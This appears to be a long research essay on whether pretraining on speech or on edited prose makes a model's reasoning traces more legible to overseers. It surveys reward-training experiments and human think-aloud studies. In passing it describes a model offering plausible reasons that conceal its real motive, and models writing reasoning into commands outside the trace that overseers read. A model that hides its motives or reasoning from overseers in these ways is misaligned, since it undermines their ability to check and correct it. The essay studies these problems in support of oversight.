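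The reply is much stronger when an overseer wants to know why a model did something. If a model picked Monday to please the mayor, the council could confirm every visitor figure in its trace and still not learn the motive. Better prose would make this worse, because the more complete the justification looks, the less reason anyone has to look for another motive. Speakers can invent reasons too. Some of Ford's speakers may have done so when they added a because-clause for a listener who hadn't yet agreed, but they had less time than a writer would to make their reasons consistent.

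A model that imitates edited prose might also pick up its confidence without the work that normally justifies it. Chafe thought writers sound more authoritative because they have time to think and expect critical readers. A model writing a reasoning trace can't revise earlier lines, and its reward usually depends on the final answer. It could learn to write "since" and "therefore" in the right places without anything checking whether the steps follow. Such a trace would still be easier to check than one that leaves out its premises, because an overseer could test the premises it states.

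### More doubt and fewer steps

If edited prose teaches models to state their premises, a model trained on much more conversation than another should hedge more in its reasoning traces, skip more steps, and more often use "this" and "that one" without saying what they refer to. One could test this by giving both models the same problems and asking strangers to list the premises they had to supply to follow each trace, as with the remark about Clinton's mother. The lists should be longer for the model trained on more conversation. These differences should be largest where people normally rely on a shared situation, as in everyday advice or late in a long task whose earlier steps the reader hasn't seen.

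If Tannen's objection is right, a model trained on lectures should instead do about as well as one trained on textbooks, while training on casual conversation or casual messages should produce gaps. Halliday's work suggests that even a model trained on conversation might make the relations between its steps clearer, with more clauses that begin with "if" and "because", while still leaving out premises.

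All these predictions assume that a model's language will fall somewhere on the human range from speech to prose. Maisto tested this by having four copies of a small Llama 3 model play a fantasy role-playing game, which people normally play aloud. He compared eight of these sessions with everyday conversations, academic discussions, transcripts of people playing the same kind of game, and fantasy novels. The model's language had a distinct pattern that matched none of them. A small model playing a game is very different from a current model reasoning about a hard problem, but the result suggests that adding more speech to the training data might not produce traces that read like speech.

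## The case that later training matters more than the corpus

OpenAI reports that o1 learned its way of reasoning from reward. If so, it may not matter much whether a model is pretrained on speech or edited prose. Developers can change a model's reasoning traces after pretraining through reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, often traces from another model. Either method could overwrite habits the model picked up from its pretraining corpus.

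Suppose a developer pretrains one model mostly on conversation and another mostly on textbooks, then gives both the same post-training. If post-training determines how a model writes out its reasoning, a reader shouldn't be able to tell the two models' reasoning traces apart.

A model can become good at mathematics through reinforcement learning without having reasoning traces to copy. Microsoft AI pretrained *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of human-written text and tried to remove anything that AI had generated. The model had therefore seen no reasoning traces when reinforcement learning began, and it later scored 97% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for school students. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need another model's traces, but weaker evidence that the corpus is unimportant, since a large collection of web pages probably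 includes many forum posts in which people work through problems.

A reward for right answers also has no obvious reason to affect style. If the librarian's model earns credit for "Monday", it earns the same credit whether its trace is rambling or tidy. Such a reward should change the style only if one style leads to right answers more often or if some accident of training favors one style, and experiments have found both.

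### One format out of several

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, ran something close to the test with the two corpora, using different formats for maths solutions in place of speech and prose. They pretrained small models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they knew everything the models had read. Each corpus contained general mathematical text and one or more sets of solved problems:

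- *TinyGSM*, with solutions written as short computer programs.
- *OpenMathInstruct1*, also with programs, in a different format.
- *OpenMathInstruct2*, with solutions in ordinary sentences.

The team then gave the models grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As training went on, they counted how many answers followed each format.

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets mixed their formats at first. Within its first pass through the training questions, it came to write almost nothing but TinyGSM programs, and its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. It also lost some variety, and by the end of this training it could solve slightly fewer questions at least once in 64 attempts.

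The winning format was not always the commonest or the most accurate one:

| Model size and solved problems in the corpus | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million; TinyGSM, plus OpenMathInstruct1 four times over | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | Almost all TinyGSM |
| 150 million; TinyGSM, plus OpenMathInstruct1 eight times over | Similar proportions; TinyGSM answers more accurate | Almost all OpenMathInstruct1, with lower accuracy than the model above |
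| 150 million; all three sets | A mixture | Almost all TinyGSM |
| 1 billion; all three sets | A mixture, with sentences the rarest and TinyGSM the most accurate | Mostly sentences |

The first row gives some support to the view that the corpus matters little, since a format that made up 62% of the answers all but disappeared. The influence of a large amount of speech added to a corpus might vanish just as quickly. But every winning format came from the corpus, and doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 changed which format won, though the resulting model was worse. Zhao and colleagues call that run a failure of reward training, but it also shows that what a model reads can determine how it writes after reward training, and that the effect need not be proportional to the amount of text. Extra speech might make no difference up to some amount and a large difference beyond it.

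Developers can partly control this with a penalty, which they often add, for straying too far from the pretrained model. With a stronger penalty, the 150-million-parameter model kept writing some answers in sentences alongside its programs, at about the same accuracy. Reward can also standardise details that don't affect the answer. A model trained only on TinyGSM gradually settled on one kind of quotation mark for the notes in its programs.

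The experiment's result may not apply to speech and prose. A very small model can probably reach the right answer much more easily by writing a program than by writing a paragraph, so a reward for right answers would strongly favour programs. Speech and prose may differ less in this respect. When Du and colleagues deleted phrases like "but wait" from their training traces, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that a reward for right answers would do little to keep or remove such phrases. The mixture in the corpus, or chance, might then matter more.

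### "Wait" before any reward

If reward mostly amplifies styles that a model already has, a model should show some signs of thinking aloud before reward training begins. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for these signs in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. They gave it 500 competition problems and found that it already stopped to reconsider, a habit of R1-Zero's that many people had credited to the reward. In one answer it wrote "Aha!" on spotting a useful identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote the stage direction "awkward silence" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

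The stage direction is some evidence of where the habit came from, since awkward silences appear in scripts, role-playing forums and some transcripts, but not in textbooks. The evidence is weak because the corpus isn't public and may also have included text from other models. R1-Zero reconsidered more often than the pretrained model, so the reward amplified the habit.

Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tracked how the ability to correct mistakes developed during pretraining. The team tested 40 checkpoints from the open OLMo-2 family, which are copies of the models saved at different points in training. They gave each checkpoint a piece of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. Six sets of tasks gave 240 combinations of checkpoint and task. In 231 of these, the model recovered at least once from errors the researchers had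 planted, and in 154 it recovered at least once from its own earlier errors. Checkpoints with more pretraining generally corrected more planted errors.

Recovering from an error on one problem in a whole set is a weak standard, and the researchers inserted the word "Wait," themselves. Their results show that pretraining teaches a model how to continue after that word, but provide less evidence about how often the model would write it unprompted.

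*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reconsidered its work in about 0.6% of its answers to MATH500, a set of competition problems. When it was given the opening of a trace by a fine-tuned version of the same model, cut off just before that version had written "wait", it reconsidered in 18.6% of cases. The fine-tuned version, which had learned from the traces of a reasoning model, reconsidered in almost every answer.

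Fine-tuning took a habit that pretraining had made possible and made it nearly universal. Whether these words serve any function in a model is a separate question. For someone choosing a corpus, the relevant figure is the 0.6% rate before fine-tuning. More unscripted speech might raise that rate, but a rise to 2% or even 5% would make little difference if fine-tuning then takes every model close to 100%.

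### What reward can add

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a style has to be present before reward training but needn't be common.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles. In some puzzles, the model got a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it got the result and had to find the starting number. Suppose someone adds 3 to a number, doubles the sum and gets 16. The backward method halves 16 to get 8, then subtracts 3 to get 5. The forward method calls the starting number *x* and solves 2(*x* + 3) = 16. The real puzzles replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on arithmetic it already knew.

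Models that had seen only the forward method levelled off at about 60% on harder puzzles, however long the reward training lasted, and those that had seen only the backward method levelled off at about 50%. Models that had seen both at first chose between them at random. With reward training, they learned to match the method to the puzzle and passed 95%. The researchers saw no new method emerge in any run.

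This suggests that varied training data is valuable, but the variety came from 2,048 worked examples in fine-tuning, not from the pretraining corpus. A developer who wants a model to talk through rejected options could probably teach it to do so late in training, with a fairly small set of examples.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested how much ability a model needs before reward training can improve it. The tasks combined two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. For example, 12345 becomes 23451 and then 53451. A small Qwen3 model learned to do each operation almost perfectly on its own but never solved a problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reward training left it at zero, because the model never produced a right answer to reward. After a hundred worked examples of combined problems, it was right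 6% of the time, and reward training then raised that to 45%.

A Gemma model with the same preparation also seemed to start from zero, yet reward raised its score to 48%. Qu found in the logs that the model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which was enough for the reward to reinforce. If thinking aloud behaves like this, a corpus might need only a little of it, and the shortage of unscripted talk that Schneier and Palmer describe would matter less than it seems. The comparison is loose because Qu counted correct solutions, not instances of thinking aloud.

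Reward can also produce steps that the corpus never contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on a game of replacing strings of letters according to fixed rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc", which becomes "a". They then rewarded the model only for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit. Well into reward training, the model began to combine rules, going from "bae" to "a" in a single step, for example. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model had solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each, but after reward training it could usually find a solution within 16 attempts.

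The new moves are harder for an overseer to check. The step from "bae" to "a" is correct, but the overseer has to work out the missing "bc". Every step in the pretraining text applied a single rule, so the reward and the limit on length together made the traces harder to follow than anything the model had read. The corpus still had some influence, because whether the shortcuts emerged depended on how pretraining had arranged the single steps.

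These disagreements are partly about which kind of post-training is meant. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compared nine pretrained models with their reasoning versions. The researchers tried to close the gap by steering the pretrained model, which meant activating its existing patterns at the right moments. This recovered about 76% of the gap when the reasoning version had been trained with reward, but only 11% when it had been trained on worked examples. Reward seems mainly to teach a model when to use abilities it already has, while worked examples seem to add new ones. So if some stage of training erases the difference between a model pretrained on speech and one pretrained on prose, it is more likely to be fine-tuning on another model's worked examples than training with reward.

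### Reasoning traces in the corpus

Developers now put worked reasoning into the pretraining corpus as well as later training, so the two are becoming more alike in content. This weakens the contrast between them.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of including reasoning data in pretraining. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One model's corpus contained only general text, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the corpus was solved problems and reasoning, much of it mathematical. All four models then had fine-tuning on worked examples, followed by reward training. The three models pretrained with reasoning data were ahead after pretraining, and their lead grew at each later stage, reaching 19% on difficult benchmarks. Extra fine-tuning did not let the model pretrained without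 that data catch up.

This is the best evidence that later training doesn't make up for everything, at least in ability. The researchers scored answers but did not examine how readable the traces were. They compared more and less worked reasoning, and did not separate speech from prose.

However, they also found that adding a small set of high-quality reasoning data to a large and varied one made little difference immediately after pretraining, but put the model 4% ahead after fine-tuning. A researcher who compared a speech-heavy model with a prose-heavy one immediately after pretraining could miss a similar effect.

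Other researchers add model-generated reasoning to ordinary documents, as Ishibashi's and Ruan's groups did. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) proposes this for pretraining text in general. *Thinking Mid-training*, from researchers at Meta, adds the reasoning in a stage between pretraining and post-training, and reports average scores 3.2 times as high as when the model goes straight to reward training.

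Outsiders have to infer how much of this commercial developers do. Pratyush Maini tried in a 2025 analysis that Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists as "Reverse Engineering a Phase Change in GPT's Training Data". To explain why models without a thinking mode had started to think out loud, Maini asked OpenAI models from June 2023 to August 2025 for the seahorse emoji and compared their responses. Maini connected the change to a rise in reasoning data in their training. There is no seahorse emoji, but heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 as keen to find an answer anyway, so the question gives a model many chances to contradict itself.

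The newsletter The Kaitchup reported a related change in late 2025, when models labelled "Instruct", which are supposed to answer without a long reasoning trace, became much better at hard mathematics and science questions. Both observations are consistent with developers training models of every kind on reasoning traces, but neither can show at which stage of training the traces were used.

It is now hard to stop language models from writing out their reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to give only the final answer, adding "Do not show any working under any circumstances." A third of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, which is more than most of the answers needed. Because a long reply doesn't necessarily contain reasoning, the researchers had a judge model read a sample of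 the long replies given under a milder version of the instruction. On grade-school problems, 63% of the sampled replies contained a real step towards the answer, and most of the rest only added text such as a restatement of the question. A commercial model, Qwen4-Max, gave long replies to 76% of those problems with its reasoning mode off, and every long reply in its sample contained a step.

Showing the models five solved questions with bare answers worked far better than asking them to be brief, and cut the share of long replies on the grade-school problems from 44% to 4%. The models evidently could answer briefly, but they kept to a habit from training despite a plain request, until they had examples to copy. Ariel and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show whether the habit came from the corpus or from later training.

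The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that a reasoning trace is ordinary text and that a model only learns where to put it. With thinking switched off, some older models wrote their reasoning into computer commands, including ones that discard their input. An overseer who reads only the official trace would miss that reasoning.

### Wording that belongs to neither speech nor prose

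Post-training can also give a model new habits of wording, beyond the styles that people already use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, mentions rose at almost the same rate in responses without the personality. Some of those responses then went into the fine-tuning data for later models, and GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, used the words even more.

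This happened in answers, not reasoning traces, and the reward was for style, unlike an answer-only reward. Still, it shows that a reward can make a rare word common even in settings where the word wasn't rewarded, and that fine-tuning can pass the word on to the next model. The number of times the corpus mentioned goblins contributed very little to the word's spread.

How developers calculate reward can also change a trace. R1-Zero's traces grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train it. GRPO scores each answer against other attempts at the same question, then divides the score by the answer's length. If a wrong answer scores −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.01, but each token of a 1,000-token answer gets only 0.001. Training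 therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting longer.

Other pressures make traces shorter. Simon Willison, who writes about software, reproduces some of GPT-5.5's reasoning about the styling of a web page, which includes "Need maybe not need. We'll replace entire app.css. Need create components." A programmer can tell that the model is going to replace a file and build some parts for the page. But "Need maybe not need" could mean that a requirement has been dropped or that it is still undecided, and the words don't show which requirement it is.

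The wording resembles the notes that OpenAI's agents wrote during the Hugging Face incident. A person talking would probably say "we might not need that", with a subject and an object. A reward or limit that favours short traces could produce this wording, as it produced the shortcuts in the letter game, but we can't tell from the sample whether one did. Some OpenAI models have gone further, using words such as "marinade" and "parted" where neither makes obvious sense.

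Reward training does not always produce clipped wording. Some newer models write more plainly, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose traces Google DeepMind calls legible. Developers also differ in what they reward. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a survey of how developers train open models, describes one developer that uses a second model to score the trace as well as the answer. This judge gave higher scores to longer traces, so the model learned to write longer ones, and the developer had to keep correcting the judge during training.

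## What people's hesitations and thinking aloud reveal

Training a model on more speech can show overseers more reasoning only if people's speech records their reasoning. Some psychologists have tested whether it does by studying where speakers hesitate and how much they knew at the time, and others by recording people thinking aloud as they work on a problem.

### What "uh" and "um" announce

The measured rate of hesitation depends on what researchers count. *Speech Disfluencies occur at Higher Perplexities* (Sen, 2020) gives a rate of about 6 disfluencies per hundred words of spoken English, including repetitions and repairs. "Uh" and "um" alone are rarer. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) reports 79,623 of them in the 2.7 million words of Switchboard, a collection of American phone calls, or about 3 per hundred words.

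Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words with meanings. Speakers use "uh" to announce that they expect a short delay and "um" to announce a longer one. In a collection of British conversations where most speakers didn't know they were being recorded, a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" only 29%.

On this account, speakers who say "um" are predicting a delay in their own thinking. The delay can have almost any cause, and the "um" doesn't show which. In Clark and Fox Tree's examples, one speaker is trying to describe a feeling and admits "can't find the word". Another is about to correct the name "Jackie" to "Pam". A third estimates what a job pays, saying "I ought to know this, I think it's about one fifty an hour". A fourth is choosing between vermouth, whisky and wine. Only the third speaker seems to doubt a fact, and we know this from the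 words around the "um".

Some researchers think fillers are symptoms of trouble and carry no message. *Do filled pauses serve a ...um... communicative function* (2025) compared people talking to themselves with people talking to others, and concluded that fillers are at least partly the involuntary result of errors in producing language. An overseer should probably hope this is right, because a symptom appears whether or not anyone is listening and doesn't depend, as a signal does, on what the speaker wants a listener to think.

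### Unpredictable words and uncertain answers

Sen tested an old idea that people hesitate before words that are hard to predict. She took 10,000 Switchboard sentences, removed the hesitations, and used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to score each sentence after each word. The score, called perplexity, is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the words up to that point. One speaker said "i'd be very very careful and uh you know checking them out". With "uh you know" removed, the score jumps from 71 to 167 at "checking", the word the speaker had hesitated before.

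Only 22% of the hesitations, however, came just before the highest score. The figure rises to 51% if the second-highest score and places within one word of the highest also count. Many of these matches are due to chance, because a short sentence has few places to hesitate. In five-word sentences, hesitations came just before the highest score about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. The effect is real, but an "um" usually doesn't mark the hardest word in its sentence. An unpredictable word also doesn't necessarily express a doubtful claim. The speaker who paused before "checking" may have been quite certain about what to do.

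Quiz questions come closer to measuring doubt. In *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993), Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 questions each, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. The correct answers were single words, so the students had no sentence to plan.

| First sound of the reply | Average time from question to answer |
|---|---|
| "Um" | 8.83 seconds |
| "Uh" | 2.65 seconds |
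| Neither | 2.23 seconds |

The students apparently sensed how long an answer would take to find before they found it. They also hesitated more before answers they were unsure of.

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the experiment and played the replies to listeners, who judged how well each speaker knew the subject. The listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came slowly or ended on a rising tone. But they gave higher ratings to an "I don't know" that came slowly or ended on a rising tone, presumably because the speaker seemed to almost have the answer.

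Brennan and Williams then edited recordings so that the reply came after either one second or five. The ratings changed in the same directions, although the editing couldn't have changed what the speaker knew. Listeners treat hesitation as evidence of doubt, so anyone who can add or remove a pause can mislead them. The experiment also found no evidence that "uh" and "um" differ in meaning, which counts against Clark and Fox Tree's account.

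The quiz results may not carry over to longer reasoning, because in a quiz the missing word is the whole claim. A student who can't find the word "hockey" is in effect unsure which sport it is. In most other talk, a speaker can struggle to find a word without doubting the claim. Barr's *Trouble in Mind* distinguishes among failing to recall a word, lacking confidence in a claim, and needing time to plan a complicated sentence. The speaker who said "Jackie" before "Pam" was describing a hospital visit and surely knew which of them was in the bed.

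Hesitation is fairly good evidence of doubt when someone gives a short factual answer, but much weaker evidence when they are in the middle of an explanation. Levelt's recordings support this, since nearly all the repairs that changed anything changed only the wording. Smooth delivery doesn't guarantee that a speaker is right, because people can repeat a familiar mistake without pausing.

### What people can report about their own thinking

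Someone who thinks aloud supplies the content that an "um" leaves out. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out the conditions under which researchers can trust such reports. In their theory, people can report the information they are attending to at that moment, which they hold in short-term memory. They distinguish three levels of report:

- *Level 1*: people say the information in the form in which they already hold it, as when someone adding up prices mutters the running total.
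- *Level 2*: people put into words something they hold in another form, such as a mental picture.
- *Level 3*: people must select, explain or infer something before they can speak. Drivers do this when an experimenter asks them to name every hazard they notice, and so does anyone who has to give reasons for a choice.

According to Ericsson and Simon, speaking changes how people think only when it makes them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. Asking people simply to think aloud shouldn't do this, but asking them to give reasons often will.

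The timing of a report matters too, because people can say what is in mind during a task but have to remember it afterwards. An experimenter who waits until the end and asks "How did you do these tasks?" may get a general theory that the person has pieced together from a few memories. Practice also makes familiar steps automatic, so they pass without attention and an expert may have little to say about the steps they do best.

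Even when these conditions hold, Ericsson and Simon don't take a report at face value. Suppose an experimenter asks people whether they broke a problem into smaller goals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because people could say it without remembering any such goal. If someone names a particular goal that suits the problem and fits their other behaviour, it is hard to explain how they could name it unless they had it. An overseer could apply the same test when a model's trace includes "I considered the alternatives" without listing any.

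Ericsson and Simon also write that people are brief and use private references when they put things into words for their own later use, and that finding words others will understand takes extra thought. So the speech that interferes least with someone's thinking may be the hardest for a stranger to follow, much like the clipped notes that OpenAI's agents wrote to themselves.

### Reports about causes

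Ericsson and Simon were partly answering Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, Nisbett and Wilson had shoppers judge which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in *The limits of introspection*, people explain their behaviour by applying their own theories about what causes what.

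Ericsson and Simon replied that in experiments of this kind, researchers ask people for information they never attended to. The shoppers had no memory of the influence, so they had to guess. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected instead that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that their results could reflect cues about what the experimenters expected.

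The reply justifies using think-aloud protocols but doesn't make people's explanations of their motives any more reliable. Suppose a colleague happened to mention Mondays that morning, and the librarian leaned towards Monday as a result without noticing. She would honestly cite visitor numbers, whether she was thinking aloud or writing to the council. An overseer who asks what influenced a decision is asking the question that people answer least reliably.

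### Whether speaking changes the thinking

A think-aloud protocol would be a poor record if speaking changed how people solved the problem. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did, though it tended to slow them down. When experimenters asked people to explain themselves, performance improved, the kind of change Ericsson and Simon expected from Level 3 reports. Some results conflict with these, and in one experiment speaking changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles.

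*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest single test. Participants played the Game of 24, combining four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, one can add 5 and 3, subtract 2 and multiply by 4. The researchers assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to work as usual.

People who thought aloud found a solution 49% of the time, compared with 53% for those who didn't think aloud on the same problems, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also took an average of 125 seconds, about seven seconds longer. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that thinking aloud slowed people down without much changing their methods. The comparison group had only 60 people, so it is quite possible that thinking aloud also slightly reduces accuracy.

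Getting people to speak at all was harder. Software prompted anyone who went quiet, but participants said nothing relevant to the task in 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts. After excluding these attempts and making other exclusions, the researchers had usable recordings from 541 people.

Participants solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Those recordings show that nearly half of those who failed on a division problem had never tried dividing. Someone who saw only the wrong answers couldn't tell these people from the ones who tried division and made a mistake. The finding depends on participants having mentioned the operations they considered, and Wurgaft and colleagues accept that they may not have mentioned everything.

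To analyse nearly 5,000 attempts, the team had a language model convert each transcript into a map of the sums the person tried. The map left out one participant's remark, "There has to be some multiplication here," because it wasn't a sum. But the remark is still reasoning, and a fairly helpful clue to what the person tried next.

### Insight and choice

Arithmetic suits thinking aloud because each step is easy to name. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) instead chose problems that people often solve suddenly. Each was a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver had to make true by moving one stick. A simple problem of this kind is IV = III + III, which becomes true when the first stick moves to the other side of the V. The 189 participants each tried five problems while thinking aloud.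 One group could use the same trick for all five, while the other needed a new trick each time.

The first group went from solving about 32% of first problems to 75% of fifth problems, while the other group stayed below 40%. When people first solved a problem, they talked for more of the time and considered about two fewer possible moves than on the problems they had failed.

They said very little about what they had learned, though. In the group that kept meeting the same trick, remarks that named the type of problem or compared it with an earlier one made up 0.3% of what people said during their first success and 2.1% during later ones. A program that compared the two groups' remarks on the same problem could not identify which people had already met that trick. The transcripts were a much better record of the moves people considered than of how they came to see the right one. Because everyone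 thought aloud, the experiment can't show whether talking helped or hindered them.

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, asked whether spoken reports contain information that people's choices do not. They used recordings of 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, first from a sample of that person's choices and then from the same choices plus what the person had said. The researchers tested every program on ten choices the language model had not seen.

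The programs based on both speech and choices predicted how people would choose elsewhere better, on average, than those based on choices alone, with an improvement for about 60% of people. This is good evidence that the spoken reports reflected something about how people decided, especially since such a small number of choices can fit many different explanations.

The speech also changed which type of program came out best. Some programs weighed up the amounts and probabilities within each gamble before comparing the two gambles, others calculated the difference in value directly, and others followed if-then rules. For 69% of people, the best program was of a different type when the language model could read their speech. This figure is harder to interpret because a language model writes different programs each time it runs, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often the best type would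 change if they ran the search twice on the same data. Speaking may also have influenced people's choices, as it did in the earlier experiment with gambles.

### Speaking for the record

People in these experiments spoke to a microphone, and nobody's reputation depended on what they said, but much recorded speech comes from people with an audience. *Disfluencies in Public and Private Speech* (Verdonik, Rupnik and Ljubešić, 2025) compared Slovenian recordings of public events, such as press conferences and parliamentary sessions, with recordings of people chatting with friends or describing their hobbies. Overall, the odds of a disfluency were 1.22 times as high in private as in public.

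Restarts, or false starts, were about four times as common per word in private as in public. They are probably the closest thing in these counts to a visible change of mind. Filled pauses such as "um" were more common in public, with odds 1.26 times as high. Judging a transcript's openness by its "ums" would therefore favor the public recordings, even though they contain far fewer restarts.

The comparison is limited because it rests on only 41 restarts, different people spoke in the two settings, and some of the public speakers had prepared part of what they said. Verdonik and colleagues mention a smaller study that recorded the same people presenting to a class and talking with friends, and it found more disfluencies in the presentations.

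The US Federal Reserve provides a cleaner comparison, because the same interest-rate committee spoke both with and without expecting its words to be published. Until 1993, most members believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. They then learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software that sorts speech by topic to study how the discussions changed, especially among newer members, who had more of a reputation to build.

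After the change, newer members referred to more data and covered more topics when the committee reviewed the economy, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. But they joined in less when the committee debated what to do. Hansen and colleagues also estimated how much each member influenced the others, and concluded that the benefit from better preparation was probably larger than the loss from more cautious debate.

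Readers would probably prefer the later transcripts for checking the committee's reasons, since those contain more data, and the earlier ones for seeing members try out a view and drop it. Publicity seems to have made the committee's speech somewhat more like edited prose.

### Which speech counts as a record

The best record of people's thinking comes when they say the steps of a task aloud as they do them, without having to explain or defend them, and the steps are easy to name. Even then, it is a record of what they attended to, with gaps where they fell silent or acted from habit. Explanations that people give later, or prepare for an audience, are poor evidence of how they reached a conclusion, even when they support it well.

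Ordinary conversation falls in between. The librarian's remarks about Wednesday count as a record of reasoning, because a colleague could check her objection against the school timetable. They would still count without the "um" before "Wednesday", which might mean she doubted the idea or was only starting to speak.

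## How much speech reaches training sets and what it does there

There are very few recordings of people thinking aloud as they work. Even if the participants in Wurgaft and colleagues' Game of 24 experiment had talked nonstop at 150 words a minute, their 6,400 attempts would have produced only about 2 million words, while language models are trained on trillions. Anyone training a model on a large amount of speech has to use talk recorded for other reasons, mostly as transcripts made by software.

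### A million hours of YouTube

In April 2024, the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that an OpenAI team had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and fed the text into GPT-4. According to the article, which the NZ Herald republished, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was on the team and helped collect the videos. Confino (2024) reported for Fortune, in *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a ‘Shakespearean tragedy’*, that an OpenAI spokesperson didn't answer specific questions about YouTube.

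If the people in those videos spoke at 150 words a minute, a million hours would contain 9 billion words. At Chafe's figure of three words a second, the total would be nearly 11 billion. Nine billion English words are roughly 12 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4's training set, but 12 billion tokens would be 0.04% of the 30 trillion that Microsoft AI used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1.

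Much of this speech was probably scripted or rehearsed, since YouTube has many news broadcasts, lectures and videos of people reading to a camera. No comparable figure seems to be public for newer models, which may be trained on either far more transcribed speech or less.

### The spoken share of a web corpus

The web also contains transcripts that people have published as pages. *Register Always Matters* estimates how common they are using HPLT v2, a large public collection of web text in which software labelled each English document by register. The documents labelled "Spoken" contain about 32 billion tokens, or about 1% of the roughly 2.8 trillion across the nine main classes. This share is approximate because a document can have several labels or none. Wikis and other information sites were the largest class, with 695 billion tokens, and only song lyrics and poems, with 20 billion, were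 rarer than speech.

The label also misses some speech, such as sermons, which belong to the "Opinion" class. Discussion forums have their own class, with 314 billion tokens, ten times as many as the transcripts. People type forum posts, but often quickly, and some work through a problem as they write. Biber found that personal letters are closer to conversation than prepared speeches are, and forum posts may well be too. A developer looking for reasoning in progress might therefore find more of it in the forums than in the transcripts.

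### What speech recognisers leave out

Software transcripts usually omit most of the hesitations in a recording. In *UMAI*, Kim (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR, a recent speech recogniser, on meeting recordings in which people said "uh" or "um" 3,067 times. It correctly transcribed 201 of these hesitations, or 6.6%.

The recogniser had mostly detected the fillers it left out. It builds a transcript one token at a time, ranking the possible next tokens at each step. Kim made it follow the correct transcript and checked the ranking wherever the speaker had said "uh" or "um". The filler usually ranked second or third, behind the word that the speaker said next. In the middle of the network, the filler usually ranked ahead of that word, and it fell behind only in the later layers. Kim then built an add-on that uses these internal signals to put the fillers back. It raised the share of spoken fillers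 that appeared in the transcript from 6.6% to 74%, and about 93% of the fillers in the new transcript were correct.

The same method did not work for repetitions or cut-off words. Qwen3-ASR tends to merge a repeated word into one, and it completes a cut-off word once it starts writing it. It might turn the "Sun-" in the librarian's "So Sun- so Monday" into "Sunday", and a reader would then think she had proposed closing on Sundays, when she may only have misspoken. The transcript would probably keep her reasons for and against Wednesday, since she expressed them in ordinary words. So a recogniser like this removes most of the "ums", which are weak evidence of doubt, and keeps most of the reasoning that people put into full sentences.

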